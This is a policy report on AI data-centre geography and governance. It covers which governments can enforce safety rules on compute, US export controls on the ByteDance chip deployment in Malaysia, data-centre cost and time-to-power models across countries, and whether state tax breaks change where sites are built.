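# Where AI Compute Gets Built and Whether Safety Rules Can Reach It

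## What does it take for a safety rule to reach a data centre?

AI data centres are buildings full of specialised chips, which companies use to train and run AI models. Training produces a model, and inference means running the finished model for its users. Both take large amounts of computing power, or "compute", and the chips that supply it have to be on some government's territory. Some researchers and officials therefore see the data centre as a promising place to enforce safety rules. These are legal duties intended to limit serious harm from AI, such as testing a model, reporting incidents, securing the model against theft or halting it on order. Whether this works depends on which governments can enforce their rules against which companies, and several governments usually have some claim to jurisdiction over a large project.

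In March 2026 Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, described a plan to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 B200 chips and probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance would use them through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm that had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. Aolani dates from late 2023 and has a Cayman Islands holding structure, according to Tom's Hardware, and it has leased older Nvidia servers to ByteDance since February 2025. ByteDance wants the new machines for research and development outside China and for customers around the world. It appears to train models in the region already. *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest models in Southeast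 Asian data centres in late 2025.

A Chinese developer can train a model in Malaysia, on chips designed in the United States, and sell it to a business in Germany. In this example, the developer is ByteDance, the company that makes the model. ByteDance is also the tenant, because it rents computing power from Aolani, the operator that runs the data centre. Malaysia is the host. A government that wants to influence the project can act at six points.

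| Point of control | In the ByteDance case | Government best placed to act | What that government controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Land and buildings in Malaysia | Malaysia and its local authorities | Permits, inspections, closure |
| Power | Grid connection and supply | Malaysia | Connection to the grid, disconnection |
| Chips | About 36,000 Nvidia B200s | United States | Export licences, future shipments |
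| Operator | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia, and any state where Aolani has its legal seat | Business licences, duties to check customers |
| Developer | ByteDance | China | Orders to the company and its managers |
| Market | Customers in many countries | Each country where ByteDance sells | Permission to sell, fines |

The United States has relied mostly on controlling chip exports. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) pointed out that when the Malaysian plan came to light, American controls limited where Nvidia's best chips could go but not necessarily who could use them remotely. The research group Epoch AI likewise described Chinese use of foreign cloud computing as generally permitted, with some restrictions on end use and on listed companies. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to close that gap with a rule requiring a licence to export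 advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), the rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls.

The details of the rule show how the six points can combine. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that foreign data centres need a licence for their chips if they supply more than a set amount of computing power, directly or through a middleman, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies with an American parent are exempt from the new country-wide requirement if they meet certain reporting conditions, presumably because the US government can regulate them by other means. The US government is thus using its control over the chips to regulate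 an operator in Malaysia based on the nationality of its tenants.

Two days after the announcement, Malaysia's government said that its data centres must comply with the American rules, even though it had a lot to lose, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, puts investment in Malaysian data centres and cloud computing at 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, and some of those projects depend on Chinese demand.

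### The right to make a rule and the means to enforce it

A government needs a legal basis for binding any of these companies. The most familiar basis is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens within its borders, whoever does it. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, call this the most enforceable form of jurisdiction, and one that all states have. Territorial jurisdiction gives Malaysia authority over the building, the power supply and the people who work there.

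Nationality is a separate basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate its own companies even when they act abroad, so China can claim authority over ByteDance's operations in Malaysia. The United States uses the same principle in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American police and prosecutors obtain a warrant for data that an American company holds, wherever the server is. An American cloud company with a data centre abroad therefore has to obey both the host country's law and American law, and the two can conflict.

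The remaining basis for jurisdiction is effects, meaning that a state may claim authority over conduct abroad if it has consequences on the state's own territory. For AI, states usually do this by requiring companies that want to sell in their market to follow their rules. Lehdonvirta and colleagues observe that the United States has jurisdiction over many of the important developers, while the European Union has jurisdiction over a market that those developers want. European regulators have a reason to examine ByteDance's model if it has a customer in Germany, even if no part of the training took place in Europe.

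Export controls fit this scheme awkwardly. Stopping a shipment at an American port is a clear exercise of territorial authority, but the November rule also covers re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within Malaysia. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so a chip can travel to Johor without entering the United States. The United States claims authority over that chip largely because of where its technology originated, which is a weaker legal basis than territory or citizenship. This has mattered little in practice, because a data centre that ignores the rule risks losing its next delivery.

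A government can have the right to make a rule without the ability to enforce it. American officials may write a rule about a data centre in Malaysia, but they need Malaysia's consent to inspect it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn that enforcing a law against infrastructure abroad is difficult and that other states may contest the attempt. Besides a legal basis, a government needs a way to detect breaches. It also needs leverage, meaning that it can make a company comply because it controls something the company needs.

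A country that hosts a data centre has physical access to it. Malaysian inspectors, for example, can visit on any working day, and the operator cannot move the building abroad. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that a government will find it easier to regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. They also concede that a host does not automatically control the models that foreigners train there. An inspector can count the servers and read the electricity meter, but would need the cooperation of engineers who may be in Beijing to learn what a model can do.

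Across the AI industry, where companies have their headquarters can differ widely from where they do their work. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, sorted the industry into 137 inputs and activities and recorded both locations for each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland take part in nine of the 137, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one linked to Vietnamese companies and four located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither link by itself establishes government control.

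### Building, company or model

A safety rule can attach to a building, a company or a model, and this affects whether it still applies when a developer moves its work to another country. A rule on a building no longer covers the work. A rule on a company still applies if the government that made the rule can still reach the company. A rule on a model applies wherever someone offers or runs the model, regardless of where it was trained.

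| Safety rule | What it attaches to | If the developer moves its work abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Register a data centre and its capacity | Building | The duty ends for that work |
| Secure the site against intruders and sabotage | Building | The new host's standards apply |
| Check the identity of large customers | Company (operator) | The duty continues if the operator's home state imposed it and the operator stays the same |
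| Report large training runs | Company (operator or developer) | The duty continues for a developer under its home state's law |
| Report serious incidents | Company, usually the developer | The duty continues |
| Test a model before release | Model | The duty continues in every market that requires the test |
| Protect a model against theft | Model, and so every building with a copy | Each new site has to meet the standard |
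| Halt on order | Building, company or model, depending on the order | Cutting the power stops one site only |

Some of these rules already exist in part. Norway requires data-centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. The proposal to check customers is borrowed from banking, where "know your customer" rules help to expose money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends such checks for cloud companies. Its case relies on most cloud providers being American and therefore subject to American regulation.

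Of the requirements in the table, halting a model is the hardest to enforce. A host country can stop whatever is running in a data centre by cutting the power. But a trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and if a copy exists in another country, the developer can run it again as soon as it finds the chips. To halt the model everywhere, a government has to bind the developer or get the help of every other host country. Copies also add to the risk of theft, because a thief needs to steal only the least secure one.

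A government can also enforce a rule about a model by controlling access to the data centre where it would be trained. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a host country could require an audit of the algorithm and the data before a training run begins on its soil. Developers who did not comply would be denied use of the data centre, but the rule would bind only those who wanted to train there.

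Other proposals would apply rules to the chip itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses an international chip registry, physical limits on how many chips can work together, and hardware mechanisms for enforcing rules remotely. Such rules could continue to apply when a chip moves from one host to another. Several of the underlying techniques still needed basic research when the paper was written.

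Sastry and colleagues give reasons for applying safety rules through data centres. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to keep from people, but large groups of AI chips are easy to detect because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power. Suppliers can also refuse to provide the chips, the chips' computing power can be measured, and only a few companies can make them. Rules applied through data centres would miss dangerous systems that need little computing power. Sastry and colleagues say that some harmful models may need little to begin with, and that better algorithms may reduce what others need.

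### Why training can move more freely than inference

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and no user is waiting for each step, so the chips can be far from the people who will use the model. They must usually sit close to one another, though, because they exchange data constantly. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Frankfurt, about 10,000 kilometres apart, takes at least a tenth of a second. That delay is negligible for a training run, though a person may notice it in a spoken conversation.

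Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the same distinction. Developers could usually send training work to American data centres without losing much performance, so cloud companies had little reason to copy their best clusters in every country. Voice assistants and similar products, however, benefit from servers near the user, and the cost of moving data can also matter.

Cost also leaves some freedom over where to train models. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, models compute as a service that countries trade and treats delay like a freight charge. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a unit of compute and sells at similar prices everywhere, so production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%. Lokshin finds that regulation, finance and distrust between countries can easily outweigh a gap of that size. Projects are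 therefore built in far fewer places than is technically possible, and how quickly a site can get electricity limits the choice further.

The law can also restrict where training happens. One of Lehdonvirta's interviewees described European organisations that needed to train large models on data that could not leave Europe. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) raises the possibility that countries with very valuable data, such as India, could force companies to do some of their training locally.

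Inference does not always have to run near its users. *WANSpec* (2026) measured response times between regions of Amazon's cloud. Greater distance generally slowed the response, but in busy regions the wait for chips could be longer than the network delay, so a request sometimes came back sooner from another continent. The added delay from distance matters less for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write a reply than for a live translator. Operators can also shift requests between regions as long as they meet their response-time targets, but *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) notes that data-placement laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limit where the requests may go.

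A country that hosts training can inspect a large, visible facility, but the developer could have chosen another country and may do so next time. Once training ends, the developer can also move the model abroad. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) describes how Chinese companies can train a model on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and then run it in China on Huawei chips. A country with many users has longer-lasting power over inference, because it can still regulate sales to those users if the servers are abroad.

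### Where the compute is

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of high-performance AI compute at around 75% in 2025, with 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic production data, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes for itself. Epoch published these figures in late October 2026 and updated the database on November 12.

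The drop from 75% to 72% does not mean that the American lead is shrinking, because the two figures measure different things. The 75% figure describes known computing clusters at one moment, while the 72% figure adds up several years of chip deliveries. In the first half of 2026 alone, the American share of new compute was 78%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. Customs records are also imperfect because of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

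Any such share also goes out of date quickly. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the world's capacity in May 2025 would be about a sixth of its capacity in November 2026.

The number of data centres in a country is a poor guide to its share of AI compute. The United States has 5,427 operating data centres, 45% of the world total, according to an Allianz Trade report summarised in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Its share of AI compute is far higher, because most data centres store files and run websites, while AI chips are concentrated in a few very large sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that about 60 sites, three of them in China, accounted for roughly 27% of the world's AI compute in July 2026,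 counting both operating sites and those under construction. If the Allianz count is right, those sites make up about 0.5% of all data centres.

Even a count limited to AI sites can rank countries' computing capacity wrongly. Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed the cloud regions where six big American and Chinese companies offered AI chips in October 2023. They found 27 in China and 22 in the United States. Eight of the American regions offered Nvidia's H100, then the strongest chip for training, and none of the Chinese ones did. Individual sites also differ greatly in capacity. Epoch estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

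A country with no large site has nothing to inspect or switch off, so the same survey gives a rough idea of how many governments could use their territory to enforce safety rules. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries hosted chips suited to training, and another 13 hosted only older chips better suited to inference. No other country hosted AI chips from these six companies. The survey left out private clusters and Google's own chips, and three years of building have surely changed the list.

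Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. All five are American, so the US government can apply rules to them as domestic companies even where their data centres are abroad. The estimate misses some owners, and it converts different chips into a common unit that only roughly matches their real performance. It also doesn't measure who uses the chips, and most of the companies that develop the leading models train and run them on chips they do not own. A safety rule for the five owners would cover most of the world's AI compute, but the people who know what a new model can do often work for the companies renting the chips.

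## What decides where AI data centres are built?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and they can choose among many countries when they build more. The costs of land, labour and even electricity influence that choice less than one might expect, because most of the money goes on chips, which cost about the same everywhere. A company therefore usually gains more by switching its chips on early than by finding a cheap place to run them.

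### What an AI data centre costs

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment would cost $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to run. It would use about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. To compare the two costs, Epoch converts the upfront cost into a yearly one, based on how long the equipment lasts and what the money could have earned elsewhere. On this basis, a billion dollars' worth of servers costs $240 million a year, while a billion dollars' worth of buildings costs $130 million because buildings last longer. The whole data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, and servers make up 60% of that.

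Electricity is a much smaller cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, computers that draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and another 14% for cooling and other overheads. On those assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. The servers cost about $5.1 billion a year, so leaving them idle for six weeks wastes as much money as the site spends on electricity in a year.

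The Institute for Progress, or IFP, an American think tank, made a similar estimate for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. It put the cost of building a data centre at $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. IFP assumed that the chip runs at 80% of that, that overheads add a quarter, and that electricity costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

0.7 kW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 ≈ $552 a year

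Power therefore costs about 5% as much as the capital. The figure is higher for newer chips and looks especially high for Vera Rubin, the successor to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The chairman of Foxconn, which builds servers for Nvidia, expects a yearly power bill of $1.3 billion per gigawatt and hardware depreciation of about six times as much, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

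| Chips | Capital cost per year | Electricity per year | Electricity relative to capital cost | Source of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $11,250 per chip | $552 per chip | 5% | IFP |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | About $7.6 billion per gigawatt | About $0.6 billion per gigawatt | 8% | Epoch AI |
| Vera Rubin | About $7.8 billion per gigawatt | $1.3 billion per gigawatt | 17% | Wccftech |

Most of the jump for Vera Rubin seems to come from the assumed price of electricity. A bill of $1.3 billion works out to about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, even if the site drew a full gigawatt all year. At Epoch's price and usage, the ratio would be about 8% again. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) find in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that the new chips' advantage per dollar is slightly smaller than their advantage per megawatt. A megawatt of Vera Rubin systems therefore costs a little more to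 own, which would make electricity a slightly smaller share of the total. IFP's 5% is too low for a typical American site today, but capital still costs more than ten times as much as power.

Computing hardware makes up most of the upfront cost of an AI data centre, which limits how much a country can gain from having lower prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* attributes $30 billion of a typical $44 billion per gigawatt to this hardware. Building in a country where everything else cost 20% less would cut the upfront cost by only about 6%. Land accounts for roughly 1% of the total.

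### What a delay costs

In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a financial model that measures how much each of these factors matters. It follows a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre with GB200 chips through twelve years of operation in ten countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. For each country, the model calculates the data centre's life-cycle value, which is the present value of its revenue minus its costs. The American data centre's life-cycle value is about $10 billion, and the table shows how much of that it loses if one condition changes.

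| Change to the American data centre | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
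| Hot climate makes cooling less efficient | $60 million |

The data centre would earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity, so a year's delay would postpone more than $2 billion of revenue. The loss would be much smaller than that because the company would also buy its chips later and still get its twelve years of operation. But money that arrives later is worth less, and the Carnegie model discounts it at 6% a year after inflation. At that rate, a project worth $10 billion today would be worth about $9.43 billion if everything happened a year later. This simple calculation gives a loss of about $570 million, close to the model's $543 million.

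The true loss could be larger. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that construction and labour tie up some capital before the chips arrive, and that companies may increasingly have to accept chips on a fixed schedule. Based on Epoch's figures, if the chips for this data centre arrived on time and sat in a warehouse for a year, they would cost their owner roughly another $500 million. A company that develops its own AI also risks falling behind its rivals, because having less compute may leave it with weaker models and fewer customers. That risk matters less to an operator that only rents out chips.

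The discount rate suits a company like Google, which can raise money cheaply. A smaller operator has to pay investors more, and at a rate of 10%, a year's delay would cut the project's value by about 9%. The Carnegie model also assumes that the owner pays for the data centre out of its own cash flow, which is becoming less realistic even for the largest companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

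If a safety rule held up this data centre for three months while officials reviewed its security plan, the delay would cost $178 million, probably far more than writing the plan.

### How the countries compare

The United Arab Emirates comes first in the Carnegie ranking, with a life-cycle value 3.5% above that of the United States, which is second. Finland and Canada follow, with India fifth and Germany last. The order fairly closely follows time to power, which runs from a project's approval until its first chips are running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate this at about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take two to three years.

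Because the countries are close together, modest changes in timing can reorder them.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| American projects take a year longer | The United States falls to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India |
| American projects speed up by nine months | The United States comes first |
| Indian projects speed up by a year | India rises from fifth to second |
| UAE projects take 18 months longer | The UAE falls to fourth |
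| Short Gulf war: six-month delay, dearer building and insurance | The UAE falls 1.7% below the United States |
| Long Gulf war: one-year delay, much dearer building and insurance | The UAE falls to sixth, 7.8% below the United States |

The war scenarios account for the conflict between the United States and Iran, which the baseline ranking ignores. A long war that delays projects by a year hurts the UAE's position more than an 18-month delay alone. The long-war scenario also includes insurance at 1% of the upfront cost each year, or roughly $40 million for a data centre of this size, about two-thirds of what it would spend on electricity at Epoch's prices.

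Speed also seems to explain less of the UAE's peacetime lead than Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest. If a three-month delay reduces the value by 1.8%, being two months faster than the United States should add only about 1.2%. Most of the 3.5% advantage must come from other factors, presumably including taxes and construction costs.

Cheap energy probably doesn't explain American companies' interest in building data centres in the UAE. Baker Institute (2026) lists abundant low-cost electricity among the Gulf states' advantages in AI, a view many people share. But GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares hypothetical 100-megawatt sites and finds that energy is cheaper in the United States and that total costs in the two countries are similar, though it leaves out the time needed to connect a large site to the grid. The GovAI paper suggests that American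 companies may be interested in the UAE because of subsidies or business opportunities, or as a hedge against delays at home.

### How far to trust the ranking

The estimates of time to power are the weakest part of the Carnegie ranking. For the United States, the researchers started with 20 projects in Epoch's database. Sites that relied mainly on their own generators took 13 months on average, and those that relied mainly on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because queues have grown and partly because the database may over-represent unusually fast projects. The ranking uses the average of the two, 24 months. The five-month adjustment is sensible, but it is larger than the gap between the estimates for the United States and the UAE.

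The evidence for other countries is thinner. The UAE's 22-month figure is based largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE, whose first 1.4-gigawatt phase Epoch expects to be complete in January 2028. For India's grid, the researchers relied mainly on two projects by the operator Colt, in Mumbai and Chennai, which took or will take about three and a half years. Elsewhere they say that a Colt data centre in Mumbai took six years from the purchase of the land. Times also vary widely between individual projects, from just over one year to about 3.6 years for the large sites in Epoch's database, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). The 18-month gap between the United States and Germany is probably real, but the order of the leading countries is much less certain.

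The Carnegie model also counts time only after a project has its main permits, because earlier planning is hard to compare across countries. It therefore leaves out much of the delay that permits cause. In a country with slow planning decisions, a company could wait far longer than the ranking implies.

Revenue is the other big uncertainty, because the ranking assumes a data centre earns the same everywhere. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared cloud prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips in January 2026, most countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korean prices were 23% higher. In their model, 5% more revenue raises life-cycle value by about 8.5%. If the premium applied to all of a South Korean data centre's revenue, the centre's value would rise by almost 40%, probably enough to move it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. The premium may not last,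 and it applies to inference rather than training. Even so, a company might reasonably accept a slow grid in a country where customers pay more.

The size of a data centre also matters. A 100-megawatt data centre was among the largest for AI in mid-2024, but by March 2026 the largest had reached about a gigawatt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that costs grow roughly in proportion to size, so their financial results should still hold. Waiting times could change, though, because a grid that can supply 100 megawatts in two years may need much longer to supply a gigawatt.

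### What makes up time to power

Most developers of large data centres want a connection to the grid. The network operator has to check whether power stations, lines and substations can handle the extra load, and in many places requests have piled up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected reported waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and northern Virginia, five to seven in the United Kingdom and under three in Malaysia. Some of these queues overstate the real demand for power, because developers often file speculative requests or apply in several places at once. Industry insiders report that two-thirds of requests disappear when developers have to pay.

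A data centre that reaches the front of the queue may still have to wait if the grid needs new equipment. IFP found that an American transmission line takes ten years to build on average, with local opposition a common cause of delay. Large transformers, which change the voltage so that customers can use the power, take more than two years to arrive in North America and sometimes five, up from about one year before the pandemic. New power stations also have to queue. American projects of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval in 2024, and then another 35 months before they began operating.

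Governments can shorten some of these waits. Texas lets new power stations connect before all grid upgrades are complete if they agree to cut their output when the lines are full. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the United States. In the UAE, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, although the grid may become less reliable if upgrades do not keep up. Finland runs several permit procedures in parallel and has spare wind power.

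Permits can be quick when officials want them to be. The Texas environmental regulator approved ten gas turbines for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene in 11 days. In Indiana, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic went through construction and air-quality permitting at the same time, and had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. A planned 720-megawatt site in Northumberland, England, is expected to start operating in 2030 and be completed in 2036. That is an extreme case, but a company that needs compute for its next model can't wait that long.

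Many American developers avoid the grid queue by generating their own electricity, usually with gas. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects for American data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power saves a year or more. Most operators plan to use it only until they get a grid connection, because it costs more per kilowatt-hour and causes local air pollution. Without on-site power, the researchers say, American timelines would be closer to Germany's.

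The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is less optimistic about gas and doubts that on-site generation is necessarily a faster route for data centres at scale. Its 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that developers had started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects. To supply a data centre reliably, developers must install 30–70% more capacity than it needs. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits of two to three years or more for large turbines, while *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the IEA report, puts the wait at five years.

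These findings are compatible because the American projects that opened 13 months after starting had mostly bought their turbines before the rush, and companies that order now will wait longer. The advantage of on-site gas is therefore likely to shrink, which would hurt the United States more than countries that rely on the grid. Fuel cells could replace some turbines, since they arrive in three to four months, but they cost considerably more.

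Getting power sooner also helps only if a company has the chips to use it. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. During the shortage, some companies may have a working grid connection but too few chips. Those companies would lose less by waiting for the grid than the Carnegie model implies.

Large AI data centres in the United States are mostly being built near cities, despite their need for power. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 under construction were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Training could happen much further away, but developers probably want the power lines, workers and roads that already exist near cities. As a result, even a data centre that serves the whole world has neighbours and needs permits from a local government.

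### When electricity prices matter

A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now", meaning that customers will take any site with electricity, whatever it costs. The price of electricity matters little in a choice between two American states, but prices differ much more between countries. British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American. In the Carnegie table, the loss from more expensive electricity grows in proportion to the price, so tripling the price would cost the American data centre about $880 million, almost exactly as much as an 18-month delay. A country that built at American speed but charged British prices would therefore be about as unattractive as one with American prices and German delays.

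Delay also matters more when data centres are very profitable. The Carnegie model starts with a rental price of $10 an hour for a GB200, whereas Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning one costs $1.84 an hour per GPU. A GB200 module contains two GPUs, so the price is about three times the cost if the $10 rents the whole module, and about five times if it rents one GPU. Each month of delay forfeits that profit. If the margin shrinks, a delay costs less, but the electricity bill stays the same.

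A small fall in revenue could make doubling the electricity price more costly than a year's delay. The delay costs about 5.4% of a data centre's life-cycle value, whatever that value is, while doubling the electricity price costs $441 million. The two losses would be equal if the data centre were worth about $8.1 billion instead of $10 billion. As a rough estimate based on the Carnegie model, an 11% fall in revenue would reduce its value by that much. AI rental prices can easily move 11% in a year.

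Margins are most likely to fall in inference, because many companies can serve similar models and newer chips keep lowering the cost of doing so. In the comparison by Ibarra and colleagues, Vera Rubin produced the same output as the GB200 for between a third and two-thirds of the cost at most speeds, so owners of the older chips may have to lower their prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the monthly revenue of their data centre to drop from nearly $200 million into the tens of millions before its chips are replaced. Its power bill, about $5 million a month at Epoch's prices, would rise from 2.5% of revenue to 10% if revenue fell to $50 million.

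Electricity prices would also matter more if power were quickly available everywhere. Companies could then compare sites that would open at the same time. Of the remaining factors in the Carnegie table, doubling the electricity price causes the largest loss. On Epoch's assumptions, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs a one-gigawatt site about $70 million a year. A country with cheap power and slow approvals has little to offer AI companies now, but it could become a strong competitor once the shortage of connections eases.

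Even if cheaper chips halved the cost of servers, electricity would make up only about 10% of the yearly cost in Epoch's model, up from 7%. Longer-lasting servers would increase electricity's share by less.

Once a company has paid for its chips, it can't get that money back, so it will keep an old chip running for as long as the chip earns more than it costs to run. Electricity makes up about two-thirds of running costs, so operators of ageing chips have a strong reason to look for cheap power, much like cryptocurrency miners, for whom electricity is usually the largest running cost.

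## Do tax breaks, permits and bans change where data centres go?

Governments have little influence over the price of chips, but they can waive taxes, speed up permits and grid connections, or ban new data centres. A tax break or a fast permit may bring a data centre to a place that would not otherwise have had one, or it may go to a company that had already chosen the site. The difference matters for safety rules because a government can attach conditions to a benefit only as long as the company would rather accept them than build elsewhere.

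### Tax exemptions

Most American states charge sales tax on equipment, and many waive it for data centres. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* counts 38 states that either exempt new data-centre equipment or have no general sales tax. A typical one-gigawatt site contains $30 billion of computing hardware, according to Epoch AI. In Northern Virginia, where the sales tax rate is 6%, the exemption would save the site's owner about $1.8 billion on that hardware, and the owner would save again whenever it replaced the servers.

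Virginia introduced its tax exemption in 2008 to win one Apple data centre for rural Mecklenburg County. Apple chose North Carolina instead, though Microsoft later built in the county, according to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd best incentive* (2026). The state then opened the exemption to many more companies. It was expected to cost $2.1 million in the 2009 budget year and cost an estimated $1.9 billion in 2025, according to the Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026), which is critical of the exemption. Five companies received 82% of the benefit in 2023. Texas at first expected to lose $130 million a year but gave up more than $1 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*.

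Critics such as LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025), in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, argue that these losses endanger state budgets. The National Taxpayers Union replies that a server is production equipment, which 46 states leave untaxed when a manufacturer buys it. This is a dispute about fairness, and neither argument shows whether the exemptions changed where anyone built. Evaluators must estimate how many data centres a state would have got without the exemption, which economists call the "but for" question.

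Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), published an influential estimate of how much business activity the exemption brings in, in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019). It valued the exemption at about $400 million between 2010 and 2017 and compared this with the operating costs, over 20 years, of the data centres that used it. The exemption came to 21% of those costs. JLARC then used a scale by the economist Timothy Bartik, which converts the size of an incentive into the share of business activity it brings in, and estimated that share at "up to 90 percent". JLARC warned that the method accounts only for cost and that nobody can verify why executives choose a site.

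The 21% also depends heavily on which costs are counted. If $400 million is 21% of the operating costs, those costs were about $1.9 billion. But at a tax rate of 5–6%, saving $400 million implies roughly $7 billion of equipment purchases, so the operating costs must leave out most of the equipment, which is the largest expense. With the equipment included, the exemption would be closer to 4% or 5% of total costs, and the scale would presumably give a far lower number of data centres due to the exemption.

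Georgia's first evaluation, in 2022, used the 90% figure from Virginia because too few companies had claimed Georgia's exemption for the state to publish their data. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, used records on 34 data centres in Georgia and a national database of sites to estimate that 30% of construction would not have happened without the exemption.

*Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (2025), a study of Minnesota by the same researchers, explains their method more fully. It is a fixed-effects regression, which compares how data-centre employment changed over time in states with different tax rules. Because the model compares each state with itself, permanent advantages such as a good fibre network don't affect the result. The model also adjusts for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. In Minnesota, the share of activity due to the exemption fell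 from 50% in the early years to 24% by 2024, as other states made theirs more generous.

| Evaluation | Method | Share of activity due to the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2019 | Size of the tax saving relative to operating costs | Up to 90% |
| Georgia, 2022 | Borrowed from Virginia | 90% |
| Georgia, 2025 | Statistical model using national data | 30% |
| Minnesota, 2025 | Fixed-effects regression | 50%, falling to 24% |

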